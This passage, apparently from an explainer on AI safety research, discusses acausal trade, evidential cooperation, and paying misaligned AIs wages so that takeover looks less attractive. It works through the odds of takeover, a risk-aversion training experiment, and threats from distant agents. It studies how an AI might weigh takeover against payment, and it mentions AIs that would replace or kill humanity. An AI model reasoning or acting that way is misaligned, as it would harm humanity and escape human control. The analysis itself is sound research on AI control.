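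Only one of Finnveden's reasons concerns the humans under the AI's power. An AI that trades and avoids conflict would also be better for civilizations elsewhere, which matters to anyone who cares about those civilizations' values. The AI would also achieve more of its own goals. ECL might give humans a reason to welcome that, if human decisions are evidence about what distant misaligned AIs decide. Finnveden thinks human decisions are weaker evidence about AIs than about aliens, since AIs' minds and situations probably differ more from ours.

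Finnveden estimates that ECL makes helping a random civilization about 2.5 times as valuable. To get this figure, he also guesses that our decisions correlate a third as strongly with civilizations that do not share our values as with those that do. With his 18 per cent overlap in values, ECL raises the value of the help from 18 per cent to 0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓, or about 45 per cent, of the same benefit to his own values. He calls his numbers terrible and gives a range of 1.5 to 10 times for the increase. For someone who already valued such a benefit at 90 per cent, ECL would raise the value only to 93 per cent.

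The estimate depends heavily on that one third. If the fraction were a hundredth, the 45 per cent would fall to 19. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. A paperclip maximizer's generosity would then give it very little evidence about what a humane civilization does. Such weak correlation is a problem for ECL but not for a payer who predicts the AI directly.

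Even if an AI fully accepts ECL, whether it spares us depends on what the distant actors want. Finnveden's condition that some of them must specifically value preserving civilizations like ours is demanding. If they would rather have a solar system full of new, happy minds than one with the surviving humans in it, the AI will replace the Earth with those minds. Matolcsi, unlike a total utilitarian, has the values this condition requires. No change to the AI can meet the condition, because it concerns the distant actors' values.

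Finnveden calls the whole topic "very gnarly" and finds it difficult to tell which changes would do good and which would do harm.

### Other features worth having

Other researchers who take acausal cooperation seriously have suggested that features besides obedience to humans may be worth instilling in an AI. One is the ability to reason well about high-stakes philosophical questions, including which decision theory to follow. Since nobody knows the right answers, it seems safer to improve an AI's reasoning than to train it towards a particular view. But this matters most if humans stay in control. If they lose control, it is unclear whether a wiser AI would be better for them.

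It may be easier to agree that an AI should not be spiteful. Many people value punishment for its own sake, and an AI that learned about justice from human writing could take the idea much too far. Near misses are a similar worry, because an AI that learned human values almost perfectly, but with good and bad reversed, could do far more harm than a paperclip maximizer.

How developers treat AIs in training may also matter. Suppose an AI wants only a little computing time, or wants developers to store its parameters and run it again one day. Humans would gladly agree to this in return for honesty, but an AI that expects bad treatment may not dare to ask.

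Researchers also want AIs to be unfussy, or easy to satisfy, and how far an AI's concerns extend matters here too. Distant agents have little to offer an AI that cares only about itself, but they can hardly hurt it either, and it doesn't mind what they do with their resources. An AI that cares about every place is easier to trade with, but it also cares what everyone does, which gives it more reasons for conflict. Developers therefore have to decide whether they worry more about conflict or about having nothing to offer the AI.

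### Goals that living humans can afford

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) observes that a misaligned AI may have little to lose. If developers will change or delete it as soon as it pursues its own goal, even a poor chance of taking over is worth a try. Humans could give it something to lose by paying it a wage to spend, after some checks, on whatever it likes.

For an AI with linear value, the wage would be absurd. If it thinks a takeover has an even chance of success, humans must offer more than half of the universe, and the AI might not believe them if they did. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs so that resources have diminishing value for them. It recommends the exponential curve used earlier for planets, now applied to money:

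u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how quickly value levels off. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it becomes.

Suppose α is 0.01, a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the AI is only 51 per cent sure that humans will pay what they promise. It prefers the offer of x dollars if

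0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10 per cent a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. With α ten thousand times smaller, the sum rises to about $3.94 million, which humans could still afford for an AI that does valuable work. A much larger α creates a different problem. The AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn a larger sum that it might not receive.

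Forethought would also use the money to buy particular services. An AI might be paid to reveal its true goal, so that researchers could study it, or to do honest work on aligning its successors. Developers could make the offers believable by building a record of paying and setting up teams or trusts with a duty to pay. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, among others, have discussed giving AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts.

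The total cost of paying an AI to cooperate depends on whether its copies care about one another. If each copy values payments to the others as much as payments to itself, 10 cents a day buys the cooperation of a million copies. If each copy cares only about itself, the same cooperation costs $100,000 a day. To be safe, Forethought would pay every copy.

Short-horizon goals also weaken the motive for takeover, but they make payment harder to arrange because humans may need years to find out whether alignment research was any good. If an AI discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, $394 today is worth the same to it as $633 in five years. If it discounts by 10 per cent a week, it would need about $23 trillion in five years. Developers who want to pay AIs for work that is hard to judge should therefore prefer patient AIs that want little over impatient ones.

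Forethought accepts that the scheme works only if the AI thinks humans are more likely to pay than its takeover is to succeed. If the AI is 99 per cent sure that a takeover would succeed and 90 per cent sure of being paid, no payment is large enough. Critics add that such deals may merely delay a takeover until it is more likely to work. Forethought hopes that weaker AIs, which still have reason to accept, will help align the stronger ones before that happens. Critics doubt this because a bribed AI has no reason to do better alignment research than humans can recognize.

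A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that deals would prevent warning shots, meaning failed takeover attempts that alert people to the danger, leaving only rebellions that couldn't be stopped. Another participant replied that an AI could show compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage. However, people may take a thwarted attack more seriously than a paid confession in a laboratory.

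### What happened when researchers trained risk aversion

An experiment suggests that the two designs may already conflict in training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as one for whom money and computing power have steeply diminishing value. They gave a description to one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which never saw the description, to respond as the first would. They did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

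The team then tested the trained models on gambles with imaginary money. In one question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the smaller prize because its choice depends almost entirely on the risk of losing everything.

When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Qwen models trained directly on ordinary gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. With the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too risk-averse and rejected every good bet in a test of close cases.

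The side effects matter more for distant payment. All four models became more inclined toward immediate reward and agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory. Three also agreed more often with causal decision theory. An AI that moved far enough in these directions would set both k and d at zero. But the changes in the models' views on decision theory were small, and all these results come from their answers to questions.

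Dhoot and colleagues think a small move towards causal reasoning suits their purpose, because an AI that treats its choice as evidence about what its copies do may become less risk-averse. Finnveden's proposal to make AIs sympathetic to ECL would move them away from causal reasoning.

### Four types of goal

The table compares what each kind of goal implies for a capable AI. Living humans make the ordinary payment before any takeover, and a payer in another branch makes the distant payment after one. The figures use the same assumptions as before, including that the AI responds to acausal offers.

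| Goal | Motive for takeover | Worth of a distant payment | Worth of an ordinary payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, universe-wide | Strong | High, at more than nine planets for the Earth | Too little, unless humans offer over half of the universe |
| Satiable, universe-wide | Weak, or none if the goal is already met | High even for a small payment, unless the goal is already met there | High if the AI stays risk-averse when it considers its copies |
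| Linear, local | Strong | None | Too little, unless humans offer over half of the universe |
| Satiable, local | Weak | None, except through simulations | High |

A linear local goal is the worst for humans, because it gives the AI a strong reason to take over and leaves nobody able to pay it. Developers could reduce the scale of the goal or extend its reach. Reducing the scale helps before a takeover, while the AI still has something to lose if it fails, whereas extending the reach helps only after humans have lost, and only if a payer exists. If developers can do only one, reducing the scale seems better, because an ordinary wage might prevent the loss.

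How much it takes to satisfy a satiable AI depends on its goal. An AI whose concern levels off after a few hundred dollars would accept $394. At the same odds, the AI described earlier, whose concern levels off after a few hundred planets, would want 393 planets. That is a tiny fraction of what a civilization with a galaxy would have, but people who live on one planet could only promise to hand them over later.

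A satiable universe-wide goal has the advantage of leaving an AI open to both kinds of payment, but caring about the whole universe can undo the AI's risk aversion. Suppose an AI can have $40 for certain or an even chance of $100, and values money at the square root of the amount. The certain $40 is worth 6.3 to it and the gamble 5, so it takes the $40. Now suppose that 10,000 copies of the AI in distant civilizations face the same choice, their gambles are independent, and the AI cares about the total they receive. If they all gamble, they will almost certainly win close to $500,000 between them, compared with $400,000 if they all take the certain amount. An AI that sees itself as deciding for all of them will therefore gamble.

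The AI could reason about takeover in the same way. If about half of its many copies across the universe will succeed, their total gain is nearly certain, so the AI will demand nearly as much as one that values resources linearly. Such an AI may accept little while it considers only itself, but demand much more once it considers the rest of the universe.

CARA avoids this problem. An agent with α = 0.01 values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38 and 10,000 independent chances at about $380,000, so it still prefers the certain $400,000. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect an AI to keep CARA preferences after reflection. It also admits that real AIs will only approximate these preferences, so an evidential reasoner with universe-wide values might still reason its way out of risk aversion.

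### Threats, offers and early commitments

An AI that cares about distant places can also be threatened with harm there. A hostile agent in another branch could predict the AI's decisions and prepare to build whatever the AI most hates unless the AI gives up resources or kills its humans. An AI with purely local goals would not care about this threat.

Risk aversion makes the danger worse. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with utility 1 − exp(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. Suppose this AI cares about the whole universe and believes there is a one in 100 million chance that a distant agent will make 10,000 red paperclips. It would give up as many as 8,158 blue paperclips to remove that chance, whereas an AI whose utility was linear in p would give up at most a ten-thousandth of one. Under the first AI's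 constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so even a barely credible threat can be very effective.

Forethought itself advises companies not to combine CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare. An AI with CARA preferences that cared only about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. If it cared about the whole universe, it would have many more such risks to rule out.

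A hostile actor can win over a linear AI with a big enough promise, even one it is very unlikely to keep, but a CARA AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size. If it is 51 per cent sure that humans will pay $394 and at most 50 per cent sure that a rival will pay, the rival cannot win it over even by offering the whole universe. Critics are less confident that humans would be the most credible bidder, and think an adversary could easily manipulate an AI that anyone can buy so cheaply.

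Early commitments could do harm even if nobody is hostile. Suppose two AIs can gain ten planets between them from a trade, and each tries to get the larger share by committing first to accept no less than eight. If both commit, the trade fails and neither gets anything. Finnveden describes premature commitments as a gamble that may improve one agent's position but risks a worse result for everyone. An AI with no interest in distant trade has less reason to rush into such commitments.

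Another risk is that the AI learns too much too early. Two people who might each lose their savings can both gain by promising to share whatever is left. If one of them finds out in advance that her own money is safe, she will no longer want the deal, and if the other knows she has looked, he will not offer it. Finnveden notes that agents who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they have not yet learned, so learning more can reduce their power. An AI could therefore lose a good bargain with a distant payer by investigating the payer's world before deciding what to do.

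Those who would still encourage distant cooperation have some answers. Finnveden suggests that ECL might discourage premature commitments, because such commitments are so uncooperative. That would be a reason to spread knowledge of ECL. He also raises the possibility of keeping early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

Some researchers propose surrogate goals to make threats less harmful. Developers could make an AI care about something harmless, such as whether anyone builds a particular kind of steel cube, and train it to respond to threats involving cubes exactly as it would to threats against its real goal. A hostile agent could then threaten to build cubes, and if bargaining broke down, it would fill its planets with cubes instead of something terrible. The agent has reason to switch to cubes only if it believes the AI will give in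 just as readily as before.

Delaying distant cooperation is fairly compatible with paying AIs ordinary wages. The wages need to work only while AIs are unsure that a takeover would succeed, which is also when developers could most easily make mistakes about distant bargains. During that period, developers could aim to give AIs satiable goals and wait until they know more to decide whether those goals should extend to distant universes. But if an AI took over before then, it might have no interest in anything a distant payer could offer.
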